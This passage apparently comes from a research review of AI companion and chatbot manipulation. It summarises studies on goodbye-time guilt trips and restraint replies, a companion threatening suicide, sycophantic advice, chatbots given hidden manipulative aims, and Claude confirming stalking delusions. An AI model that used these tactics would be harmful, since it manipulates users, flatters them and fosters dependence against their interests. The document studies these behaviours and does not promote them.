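| Physical or coercive restraint | Describes holding the user back, or implies they need permission to go | 13% |
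| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. The lonely plea at bedtime is a case of emotional neglect.

The study's best-known figure, that 37.4% of replies were manipulative, is an average over five apps. It excludes the sixth, Flourish, a mental health and wellness app that gave no manipulative replies. Over all 1,200 replies, the rate is about 31%. Excluding Flourish is reasonable if the question is what ordinary companion apps do, but a reader who sees "six apps" and "37.4%" together will probably assume the figure covers all six. The figure was 43% in an early abstract, and it is still given as nearly half in the closing discussion of the later version.

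The rate also varied widely between apps. PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply to 59% of goodbyes and Talkie to 57%, compared with 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so those rates partly reflect which characters people like there. Flourish is only one app, but it shows that a company can offer a friendly chatbot that doesn't manipulate people when they say goodbye.

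De Freitas said in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that the number was "much, much larger than any of us had anticipated". The article also says that users stayed on the apps longer in response, but this conflates two parts of the research. The apps were replying to software posing as users, while the people who stayed longer were talking to a chatbot the researchers had built. The researchers did not measure how long real Replika users stay after a plea.

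### What the replies do to people

The researchers ran their own chatbot, Jessie, on GPT-4 and paid 1,161 people $3 each to chat with it for 15 minutes. Participants then saw a message that the required time was over and chose one of three goodbyes to send. Jessie answered with a friendly farewell or with one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. The researchers didn't test ignoring the goodbye. Participants could then press a button to leave or carry on for up to ten more minutes. They received a small bonus for each extra minute but didn't know about it in advance, so they can't have stayed for the money.

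The last column of the table below comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people each read one of these replies in a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Jessie's reply | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
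| Emotional pressure to respond | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the ordinary goodbye. The headline claim that such replies raise engagement by up to 14 times refers to the number of messages people sent after the fear-of-missing-out reply. They sent an average of 3.60 messages after that reply and 0.23 after an ordinary goodbye, a ratio of almost 16. The researchers seem to have reported the increase instead of the ratio, since the same method produces the "6x" and "5x" they report for words and time. Both multiples are large mainly because people who received an ordinary goodbye wrote almost nothing afterward. The strongest reply kept people for about a minute and 20 seconds longer than the ordinary goodbye.

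The plea of loneliness, which combined "I exist solely for you, remember?" with a request not to leave, was the weakest of the five. People stayed 26 seconds longer after it than after a friendly farewell, and sent less than one message on average. That is far less than half an hour of lost sleep, but the experiment stopped after ten minutes and could not have detected a delay that long. The time people stayed after the plea also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 91 seconds around an average of 42, so most people probably left almost at once and a few stayed for several minutes. Those few matter more to the question of autonomy than the average does, but the averages don't show who they were.

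Participants then rated how angry, curious, guilty and entertained they had felt when Jessie's reply arrived. De Freitas and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of a reply's effect came through each feeling. This meant testing whether the reply raised the feeling, and whether people who felt it more strongly also stayed longer or wrote more. Anger went with more messages and more words but no extra time, which fits people sending an angry retort and then leaving. Curiosity helped to explain the effect of the fear-of-missing-out reply, in which Jessie said there was one more thing it wanted to say. When Jessie pleaded loneliness, curiosity seems to have shortened conversations instead. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

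The enjoyment result is important evidence that these replies are manipulative, because it suggests that people didn't stay for enjoyment. The guilt result is less informative. The researchers had expected it because people mostly feel guilty towards those they are close to, and 15 minutes is too short to become close to a chatbot.

Curiosity leaves much of the fear-of-missing-out reply's effect unexplained. A follow-up experiment with 1,160 people compared this reply with an ordinary goodbye. The increase attributable to curiosity was only 6 or 7 seconds and about a quarter of a message, assuming that the published coefficients are in those units. In the first experiment, the same reply had added 82 seconds and more than three messages.

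Politeness may explain some of the rest. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote at least one more message after a manipulative reply. About 43% of these participants answered politely, and 75% repeated that they were leaving. After repeated pleas, one person told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too." The rating scales measured guilt but not politeness, so the statistical analysis could not have detected this.

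The comparison also has a weakness, because the friendly farewell closed the conversation while each of the other five replies left something to respond to. The experiment had no version in which Jessie asked a harmless question, such as what the participant was having for dinner. Some of the measured effect therefore probably comes from the ordinary habit of answering when spoken to. A company can still exploit that habit, but it would be an exaggeration to call every such question emotional manipulation.

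The follow-up also varied the length of the conversation before the goodbye, and the reply worked equally well after 5 minutes and after 15. This shows that the tactic doesn't need an established relationship. Such a relationship might still change the effect, but the follow-up couldn't test this because both conversations were very short and all the participants were paid strangers who said goodbye when the researchers told them to.

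From a company's point of view, the plea of loneliness looks like a bad tactic. People who read it stayed for the shortest time and were almost as keen to quit as those who read the reply in which Jessie grabs the user by the arm. The fear-of-missing-out reply kept people longest. Though they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, they were no more inclined to quit, complain to others or see the company sued than people who read the neutral one. A company that tested its replies for both session length and customer loyalty would probably drop the plea of loneliness and keep the fear-of-missing-out reply. Public criticism could have the same effect, since the plea is much easier to make fun of.

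### Romantic companions

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker of the University of Washington interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun romances with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. Ten of the romances were ongoing. Thirteen participants also shared chat excerpts in response to prompts about moments such as a bedtime conversation.

Chen and Hiniker define relationship-based deceptive patterns as interface features that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users act in the product's interest instead of their own. The definition covers more than goodbyes. One participant told his companion that he was tired of studying and asked how it was. It replied that his tiredness had made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. He immediately asked what was worrying it, and the conversation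 moved from his bad day to the worries it had described. His companion was ChatGPT, which is not sold as a romantic partner. Six of the 16 participants had formed their relationship on a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Grok.

Other companions demanded reassurance. When one woman said good morning to hers and told him she loved him, he repeatedly asked whether she meant it or was only using him. Another woman's companion messaged her while she was visiting her boyfriend, asking why she was with somebody else. A third woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". On one app, a companion would angrily block his user after an argument, and she would have to win him back.

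In the most alarming case, a woman on Character.ai tried to break up with a companion who had become possessive about her clothes, and he threatened to kill himself if she left. Another user had based the companion on a character in a novel who has a mental illness, but the woman didn't know the book and had thought he was a gentleman. Responsibility is hard to assign. The user who wrote the character may have wanted only to be faithful to the novel, and the company supplied a model that would play him to a stranger without warning her. Chen and Hiniker write that AI companions are designed to hold on to their users, but they studied conversations, not companies' instructions or plans. Their definition doesn't require a designer to have that aim, because it depends on whose interest the pattern serves.

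Companions did not always try to keep users away from other people. When the Replika user said she wanted to go out and meet people, her companion agreed that she should, and added that it would always be there until then. Some users also welcomed things their companions made up. A woman who felt lonely while travelling sent her companion a photo of the place, and it recommended a real restaurant where it claimed to have eaten on a business trip. She knew the trip was invented, but for that moment she no longer felt lonely. An autistic man thought that $40 for a companion that claimed to have family troubles like his was money well spent, because it helped his mental health.

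These accounts don't show how common any of this is. Chen and Hiniker recruited through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and approached some people who had already posted about their companions. Participants also chose which excerpts to share. But several felt obliged to look after a companion that said it needed them, which suggests that guilt could matter a good deal more after six months than after the 15 minutes people spent with Jessie in the experiments.

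### Advice that takes the user's side

One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study said that if she had a problem with her boyfriend, her companion would tell her she was right and he was wrong. She liked this and turned to the companion more often because of it.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues compared people who asked a sycophantic model for advice about an interpersonal conflict with people who asked a non-sycophantic model. Those who received sycophantic advice were less willing to repair the conflict. They also rated the model's answers as better, trusted it more, and said they were more likely to use it again. Both studies that measured these reactions found the same pattern.

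One possible reason, based on an exploratory analysis of the models' answers, is that the sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Suppose a man has missed his friend's birthday dinner because he was tired. One chatbot tells him that he was right to put his health first. Another says much the same but adds that the friend may have felt let down. The first hasn't told him anything false, but in Noggle's terms it has moved a lever by directing his attention away from something that matters. He is unlikely to notice because nothing in the reply looks odd.

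Cheng and colleagues argue that anyone can be susceptible to flattery, not only people who are vulnerable or know little about technology. But in the training experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model gave harmful replies only to a small group of gullible simulated users. These findings are compatible, since flattery can work a little on almost everyone, while encouragement to take drugs works on a few.

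The result is limited because participants reported what they were willing to do, and people who say they won't apologise sometimes do. The experiments also compared one chatbot with another, so part of the gap could come from the non-sycophantic model nudging people towards making up. Repairing a relationship isn't always right, either. If a friend has been cruel, a chatbot that takes the user's side may be giving good advice. Still, it is worrying that users trusted the model more when it left the other person out. Because training rewards what users approve of, a company that follows its ratings will tend to get more of this behaviour.

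### Chatbots with a hidden aim

A sycophantic model supports whatever the user already favors. Other experiments have tested chatbots instructed to pursue a goal the user doesn't know about.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised trial with 233 people, who made financial decisions such as purchases or emotional ones such as how to handle a conflict. Each person talked to one of three chatbots: one designed to help, one designed to influence the user covertly towards a hidden aim, and one that also had a set of established psychological tactics for doing so. People who talked to the manipulative chatbots shifted towards the harmful options. The chatbot without the tactics could work as well as the one with them, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that such manipulation could spread widely because it takes no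 expertise.

That conclusion is plausible, but the trial was small. If the groups were equal, each had fewer than 80 people, split between two kinds of decision. A comparison of that size can easily miss a moderate difference, so the tactics may have an added effect that the trial could not detect.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied a larger sample of 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Participants picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely with no one to talk to. They rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100, discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and rated the statement again. In four of the six groups, the model had a hidden aim and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The aim was harmful in two of these groups and benign in the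 other two, and the researchers also varied whether the model received a profile of the user. The model had no hidden aim in the remaining two groups. For the question about loneliness, the harmful aim was to make the user more dependent on the AI.

Beliefs moved by about 16 points out of 100 on average, but this figure counts movement in either direction and includes people whose chatbot had no hidden aim. The median change was close to zero, so a typical participant hardly moved while others moved a long way. A better measure of steering is the odds of shifting towards the harmful belief, which were about twice as high in the groups whose chatbot had a harmful aim. Doubling the odds less than doubles the chance, so if 20% of people would have shifted anyway, the figure would rise to 33%.

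The word "harmful" is also debatable in the lonely user's case, where the study measured the shift by agreement with the statement "AI can provide emotional or mental health support". That statement is at least partly true, and someone who agrees with it more strongly after a helpful conversation may simply have learned something. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that people can read such statements differently, and treat this as a realistic feature of everyday beliefs. When they repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 new participants, beliefs moved by almost exactly the same amount.

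Their most useful finding may be that scores for deception and manipulative tactics were almost unrelated to how far people's beliefs moved. They scored all 1,035 conversations with several published methods that use a language model to detect such tactics. Only a general rating of the chatbot's persuasiveness had a significant correlation with belief change, at just 0.14. When GPT-4o instead read the conversation and predicted the person's new rating directly, its predicted shifts correlated with the real ones at 0.46. Someone who scans chat logs for guilt trips and false urgency may therefore find many examples without learning whose beliefs changed.

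A much larger project at Google DeepMind had similar results. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) report nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investment and health. All participants received one-sided information, in one of three forms. About a third read arguments on flip cards. Another third talked to a version of Gemini with a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions not to deceive anyone or make things up. The rest talked to a version with the same kind of goal but instructions to use specific manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and social pressure.

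The researchers measured participants' beliefs before and after, then gave them a chance to act. In the policy studies, participants could sign a petition and donate some of their bonus to a campaign group. In the investment studies, they could stake part of a bonus on the fund they had chosen, and in the health studies they could exchange it for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers had invented all the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

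On public policy, the version instructed to manipulate used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its replies, and the version given only a covert goal did so in 8.8%. A language model counted these replies after the researchers had checked it against human judgements. Yet the two versions changed minds and won signatures at similar rates, and both did better than the flip cards.

The results were less consistent on investment and health, where the instructions to manipulate did add to Gemini's influence in some cases. On investment, they made Gemini better at strengthening views that people already held, but no better at reversing views or getting people to stake their bonus. On health, only the manipulative version beat the cards at reversing preferences, and the version with just a covert goal was worse than the cards at strengthening them. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's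 safety training on health made it repetitive, and participants did rate it as less knowledgeable and less engaging on that topic. The health cards may also have been unusually convincing, because they were presented as containing reviews from a focus group.

Results also varied by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States. Participants in India were more likely to act on health and policy even though their existing beliefs strengthened less. This is a reason for caution about the other experiments described here, which mostly studied people in Western countries.

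### How much of this is emotional, and does it last?

In the DeepMind policy studies, users were less likely to change their beliefs or take the action Gemini promoted when it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it disparaged other people or made them doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not adjust them for the number of comparisons. Gemini may also have used guilt mostly when a user was already resisting, which would explain why guilt was linked to failure. Still, the result agrees with the experiment on goodbyes, where the plea of loneliness was the least effective tactic.

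*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) separated feelings from decisions more directly. In the study, 360 people each discussed donating to charity with one of eight chatbots. The chatbots' language was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational, in every combination. The researchers predicted that optimistic, authoritative and emotional chatbots would raise more money.

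The chatbot's overall personality had no significant effect on donations, but it did affect how people felt. Those who talked to a pessimistic chatbot were in a worse mood, cared less about the cause, and thought the chatbot less competent and less trustworthy, yet they tended to give more. This is puzzling because, across the whole study, people gave more when they trusted the chatbot and thought it competent. One explanation is that people who feel bad give money to feel better, and that this outweighs their lower opinion of the chatbot. Genç and colleagues favour a similar explanation, and warn that companies could use gloomy language to make users more compliant. The pattern may also be partly chance, since only about 45 people talked to each personality. There is stronger evidence that a persona can change someone's mood without much changing what they do.

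Much of the steering in the hidden-aim experiments looks like ordinary persuasion. The DeepMind participants who only read flip cards also received arguments for one side, and chatting with Gemini often persuaded people more than the cards did, perhaps because they could ask questions. Akbulut and colleagues cite work on political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, which found that chatbots were convincing mainly because of the amount of factual information in their replies.

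Persuasion by facts can still weaken a person's autonomy if somebody has chosen the facts for a purpose that the person doesn't know about. For example, a user might ask a chatbot about savings accounts and receive six accurate reasons to choose the one offered by the company that pays for the chatbot. She can weigh these reasons, and none of them appeals to her emotions, but she has no cause to suspect that the chatbot left others out. On the view that manipulation is hidden influence, this is a clearer case than the lonely plea, which she could at least recognize as an emotional appeal.

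The most clearly emotional effects are annoyed participants' retorts, the reassurance people gave to anxious romantic companions, and perhaps the pleasure of hearing that one was right. Curiosity about "one more thing" is harder to classify. It is a feeling, and Jessie's message was written to provoke it, but a friend who says the same words at the door usually isn't manipulating anyone, because the friend does have something to say.

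There is little evidence on how long these effects last. The goodbye experiments ended within ten minutes of the goodbye. The DeepMind studies measured beliefs and choices in the same session as the conversation, and Shen and colleagues state that they don't know whether the shifts they found would last a few hours. They cite, however, a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But that chatbot was trying to correct false beliefs, and the effects of a covert sales pitch might fade faster, especially once the user talks to somebody else.

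In the interviews in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, the woman whose companion threatened suicide said the conversation had left her scared to try a relationship with an AI again. This is the clearest lasting effect reported, and a company would not want it.

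## Attachment, dependence and lost judgement in long-term use

A plea that keeps someone online for an extra minute does little harm on its own, but a person who talks to a chatbot every day for months might change in ways that a short experiment can't detect. He might see less of his friends, stop trusting his own judgement, or develop emotional dependence, a need for the chatbot that he finds hard to control and that harms other parts of his life.

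Much of the disagreement about these effects comes from differences in study design. A randomised trial assigns people to chatbots at random, so if large groups differ at the end, the chatbot is probably the reason. Surveys and studies of online posts compare people who chose how much to use a chatbot, and the heavy users may have been different to begin with.

### Four weeks of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran together. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, which produced more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more engaging one, and to discuss personal matters, non-personal matters or whatever they liked, making nine groups of about 109 people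 each. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

The revised abstract reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions. An earlier version, quoted by 404 Media, said that some chatbot use "initially appeared beneficial in mitigating loneliness". With groups of this size, the trial could have missed a small effect. It also can't show whether using ChatGPT at all makes people lonelier, because every participant used it.

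People who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and less contact with others. This comparison wasn't randomised. Participants were randomly assigned to type or speak, but they chose how long to use the chatbot.

Heavy users of a chatbot can be lonelier than light users even if the chatbot hasn't changed anyone's loneliness. In a group of 100 lonely people and 100 people who aren't lonely, if 60 of the lonely ones and 20 of the others become heavy users, then 75% of heavy users are lonely, compared with 33% of light users. Measuring loneliness at the start of a study lets researchers compare people who began equally lonely. But a man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more, and a measurement from the first week can't account for that.

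Heavy use may still cause some of the loneliness, but Fang was wary of people concluding that more use will necessarily do harm, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*. To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to assign people to different amounts of use.

### A model steered to seek a relationship

A larger British project varied the persona itself. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used a technique closely related to persona vectors. They trained a vector for relationship-seeking behaviour, which includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. They then added it to the activations of Llama-3.1-70B at different strengths:

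new activations = original activations + λ × relationship-seeking vector

The multiplier λ controls how warm the model is and how strongly it seeks a relationship with the user. At +1 both are strongest, at 0 the model behaves as usual, and at −1 it is cold and formal. Users can't override this setting through conversation as easily as they can a written instruction.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five doses. Participants talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% of them finished. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed emotional topics or government policy, and whether the model could access their earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. Both groups came from the same recruitment pool, but people were not randomly assigned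 between them, so comparisons of one conversation with a month of conversations are weaker evidence.

The table compares people whose model sought a relationship (λ above zero) with people whose model avoided one (λ below zero).

| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
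| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Relying on it between conversations | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

These averages don't show how people's responses changed over time. In the first conversation, people found the warm, relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, partly because the warm models had lost some appeal and partly because people had come to like the cold ones. People in every group also felt less understood over time, and this decline was fastest with the warm models. Yet sadness at the end of conversations rose by about two points a week, again fastest with the warm models.

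Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a split between liking and wanting, in which a person can keep seeking something that gives less and less pleasure. Psychologists also use this distinction for drugs and gambling. The interpretation is reasonable but relies heavily on the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model and their sadness rose most. People are often a little sad when something ends, even if they were getting tired of it.

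At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did so. They were about twice as likely to do this after a month as after a single conversation. But people also said goodbye fairly often to the coldest model, so the overall goodbye rate did not differ significantly between warm and cold models. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, about five times the rate for the others.

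Engagement, attachment and the intention to seek AI companions all peaked at a moderate dose, λ = 0.5, and people liked the most intense version less. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimated that the median model from 2025 matched a dose of about 0.28. That is more than half the dose with the strongest effects, although another language model did the scoring.

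After a month, there was no detectable difference in wellbeing between people who used warm models and those who used cold ones. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but a very small average effect. For social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, the difference was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). Warm models did improve people's mood just after a conversation, by 2.5 points on average, but this benefit shrank over the month.

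The choice of topic mattered slightly more. After a month, people who discussed emotional subjects had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed policy. They were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, so Kirk and colleagues suggest a lost opportunity rather than direct harm. This would mean that four weeks of discussing British policy with a chatbot improved emotional health, which is a little surprising, and the comparison with the single-conversation group was not randomised.

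The researchers also looked for individuals who wanted the model more while liking it less. They found this pattern, which they call a dependency profile, in 23% of participants. They estimate that giving people a relationship-seeking model instead of a cold one raises the share who show it from roughly 21% to 25%, or one extra person in every 23. When the conversations are also about emotional topics, the estimate rises to one extra person in every 11.

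These figures are easy to overstate. The profile depends on whether a person's ratings rose or fell, so some people will fit it through ordinary fluctuation. A participant can also fit it without neglecting work or friends, so fitting it does not amount to emotional dependence as defined above. The difference between the randomised groups is more informative than the 23%.

After a month with a warm model, participants were more inclined to seek AI companionship, though the model was no more helpful and left them no better off. This change in what people wanted may be the most interesting result for autonomy. A single conversation had no such effect. The warm models also raised participants' impression that AI is conscious by 11 points, and their belief that it really is by about 5. A user who half believes that a companion has feelings has more reason to feel guilty about leaving it.

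The result also shows a weakness in training models on raters' approval. Raters usually judge a reply in one short interaction, when a warm model's advantage is largest. A company that relied on these ratings would overestimate how much people would enjoy the same persona a month later.

### Loneliness with and without AI

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* cites earlier work in which AI companions reduced loneliness. How long this benefit lasts is less clear. The paper also cites a randomised trial in which relationships with AI companions took time and energy away from other people, at least for some groups.

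In a preregistered two-week study, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned college students to exchange daily messages with a student they didn't know, message a supportive chatbot, or write a sentence a day in a journal. The abstract appears in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Thomas, drawing on press coverage in notes with the same title, reports that loneliness fell by about 9% with the human stranger and about 2% with either the chatbot or the journal.

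A 2% fall is not harmful, and a student with nobody to text might reasonably want it. But writing one sentence a day in a journal worked just as well, so the chatbot's conversation probably contributed little. Li told 404 Media that AI can ease negative feelings but can't replace people in building connections.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Those who stopped for fourteen days became less lonely than those who stopped for one day (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). They also spent more time socialising and met more people in person. In their written answers, participants described asking other people for help with tasks they would have given to an AI.

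Of these users, 84.4% said they used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and most did not treat it as a companion. Even without a manipulative persona, someone who asks a chatbot rather than a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet misses the conversation that might have followed.

That could explain why the trials seem to disagree. If AI makes people lonelier mainly by replacing small contacts with others, then a warm model and a cold one should affect loneliness about equally, as Kirk and colleagues found. The same goes for a spoken chatbot and a typed one. Only comparing people who use AI with people who don't would reveal the effect.

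The evidence for this is still weak. Participants knew whether they had given up AI, which can affect how people answer questions about their social lives, and a p-value of 0.03 is not very strong evidence. The difference in loneliness was also larger two weeks after participants resumed using AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). Perhaps they had rebuilt some habits in the meantime, but if everyday AI use were steadily making them lonely, one would expect the benefit to shrink once they resumed.

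Studies without random assignment can cover a longer period. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used Reddit posts for a quasi-experiment, which approximates a randomized trial by comparing changes in people who start using something with changes in similar people who don't. The results were mixed and included more language about loneliness in companion users' posts. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that the study covered two years and that relationships with a companion seemed to go through stages familiar from human ones, with reliance gradually deepening.

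Matching people by their past posts is better than just comparing users with non-users, but it can only account for what they wrote. A woman who starts using an AI companion the week after a bereavement may not have mentioned the death on Reddit. Posts also record how people write about loneliness, which is related to, but not the same as, how lonely they are.

### People who struggle to stop

Averages from a general population can hide a minority who are in serious trouble, and several researchers have studied them directly. A Carnegie Mellon-led preprint from 2026 analysed 2,782 Reddit posts and included interviews with 16 people who had found it hard to disengage from AI companions. IBTimes UK's *AI Breakups Are Leaving People Totally Shattered* reports that the study calls the problem "addictive intimacy" and examines how the qualities that make these relationships rewarding can also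 make them hard to leave.

If a companion chatbot is patient, attentive and available at three in the morning, its user has good reasons to come back, and no single reply has to trick her. This differs somewhat from the usual picture of a manipulative chatbot. The pleading messages that some companions send when users leave would make leaving harder for someone who already finds it difficult.

The same article describes a woman in her twenties, called Anne, who used Character.AI intensely for 15 or 16 months. She sometimes chatted with fictional characters for six to eight hours a day and hid this from her boyfriend until he found the conversations on her laptop. She says it contributed to the end of their relationship. If her account is accurate, this is close to emotional dependence in the full sense, because it harmed a part of her life she cared about.

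The case of Sónia Veenstra, a former clinical psychologist from Lisbon, is harder to classify. She spent two years with a companion called Steve and wept when the relationship ended. A few months later she grew close to another companion on the same app, and they became a couple. She may have been unable to stop, or she may have enjoyed the first relationship and wanted another.

Karen Shen and colleagues at the University of British Columbia studied 334 Reddit posts by people who felt addicted to chatbots. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that the habit was affecting people's daily lives, and that it may be partly due to chatbots being designed to grant almost any request instantly. It does not present the addiction as a clinical diagnosis.

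Posts like these are good evidence that the problem exists and of what it is like, but poor evidence of how common it is. Researchers who look for people who can't stop will find them even if they are rare, and contented users seldom write long posts about their use.

A community of enthusiasts gives a different impression. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit forum about AI companionship, and 71.0% of them mentioned no harm. Emotional dependency or addiction was the most common harm, at 9.5%, and 4.6% of posts described confusion about reality or feeling detached from it. Only 1.1% explicitly described replacing human relationships with AI ones. But a post that mentions no harm may be about something else, and users who became distressed may have left the forum.

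Grief is one of the clearer signs that the bond matters to users. One member of that forum compared losing a companion to the death of a good friend. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports new research in which some users grieved when a company updated their companion's personality. Even users who were happy with the relationship thus lack control over it, because the company can end or alter it without giving them any say.

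### Whether this is attachment or addiction

In everyday speech, people are attached to anything they would miss. Psychologists usually use the word more narrowly, for a bond in which someone turns to a particular figure when distressed, feels safer with that figure around, and protests at being separated from it. Addiction normally requires a loss of control and continued use despite serious harm. Neither sadness at the end of a four-week study nor long hours of use establishes attachment in the narrow sense, though the sadness is consistent with it.

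A critical narrative review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* examined 12 studies of bonds with robots and AI chatbots. According to the review, as reported in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026), people can form meaningful connections with them, but the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The review describes involvement as a wide spectrum.

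This conclusion covers only what 12 studies have shown, so some users may still be addicted, but it is a reason not to use clinical words like "addiction" confidently. When a questionnaire study reports "AI addiction" in a group of users, readers can check whether the questions established that people had lost control and come to harm, or only that they used a chatbot a great deal and would miss it.

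Calling someone's chatbot use an addiction affects how people respond to it. If a man is addicted, his family may look for treatment, but if he is lonely and the chatbot is the best company he has, taking it away could leave him worse off.

### How common it is

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week, or one in 670, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The company looked for attachment that seemed to come at the expense of real relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It could judge this only from messages, so it would miss a user who never mentioned that he had stopped seeing friends.

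Anthropic has newer data, from December 2025, but they measure conversations rather than people. Sharma and colleagues found severe attachment in more than one in 10,000 conversations with Claude, meaning that users had tied their identity to the chatbot, with statements such as "I don't know who I am without you." This rate isn't comparable with OpenAI's figure, partly because the definition is stricter. Attached users probably also ask for recipes and help with emails, which lowers the rate per conversation but doesn't make them any less attached.

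Emotional use of AI is much more common than signs of trouble. Before Kirk and colleagues began their trial, 33% of their British participants reported using AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% reported doing so daily. Most of these users turned to general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used a product designed for companionship. A count of companion-app users would therefore miss most people who use AI this way.

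### Lost judgement in Claude conversations

A person can also lose control over her beliefs and choices without feeling attached to anything. Sharma and colleagues studied this in the 1.5 million Claude conversations mentioned earlier, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A chatbot can contribute to each of these problems.

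| Kind of disempowerment | How it can arise | Example at the severe level | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot's replies lead the user towards false beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | The user trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance | None detected |
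| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values | The user hands over many decisions across different areas of life | 0.018% |

The study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment rather than actual disempowerment. In its example, a doctor controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient understands about his illness, so any consultation has the potential for disempowerment. Whether it actually occurs depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's best interest, as the patient sees it. Similarly, a woman who asks Claude whether to leave her husband and follows its advice may be giving up her own judgement, or she may have already decided and wanted to hear the reasons once more.

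Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds was rarer, but still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind, as did about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

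Flattery caused reality distortion more often than invented facts did. Most often, Claude agreed too readily with what the user already believed. The next most common pattern was false precision, such as giving exact odds for something nobody could know. Users were most often at risk of misjudging another person's mind, as when a chatbot hears one side of a quarrel and declares that an ex-boyfriend is "clearly a narcissist". In the most alarming conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that the user was being stalked, and the stories grew more elaborate with every confirmation. Users commonly took an active part, seeking out this agreement and building on it.

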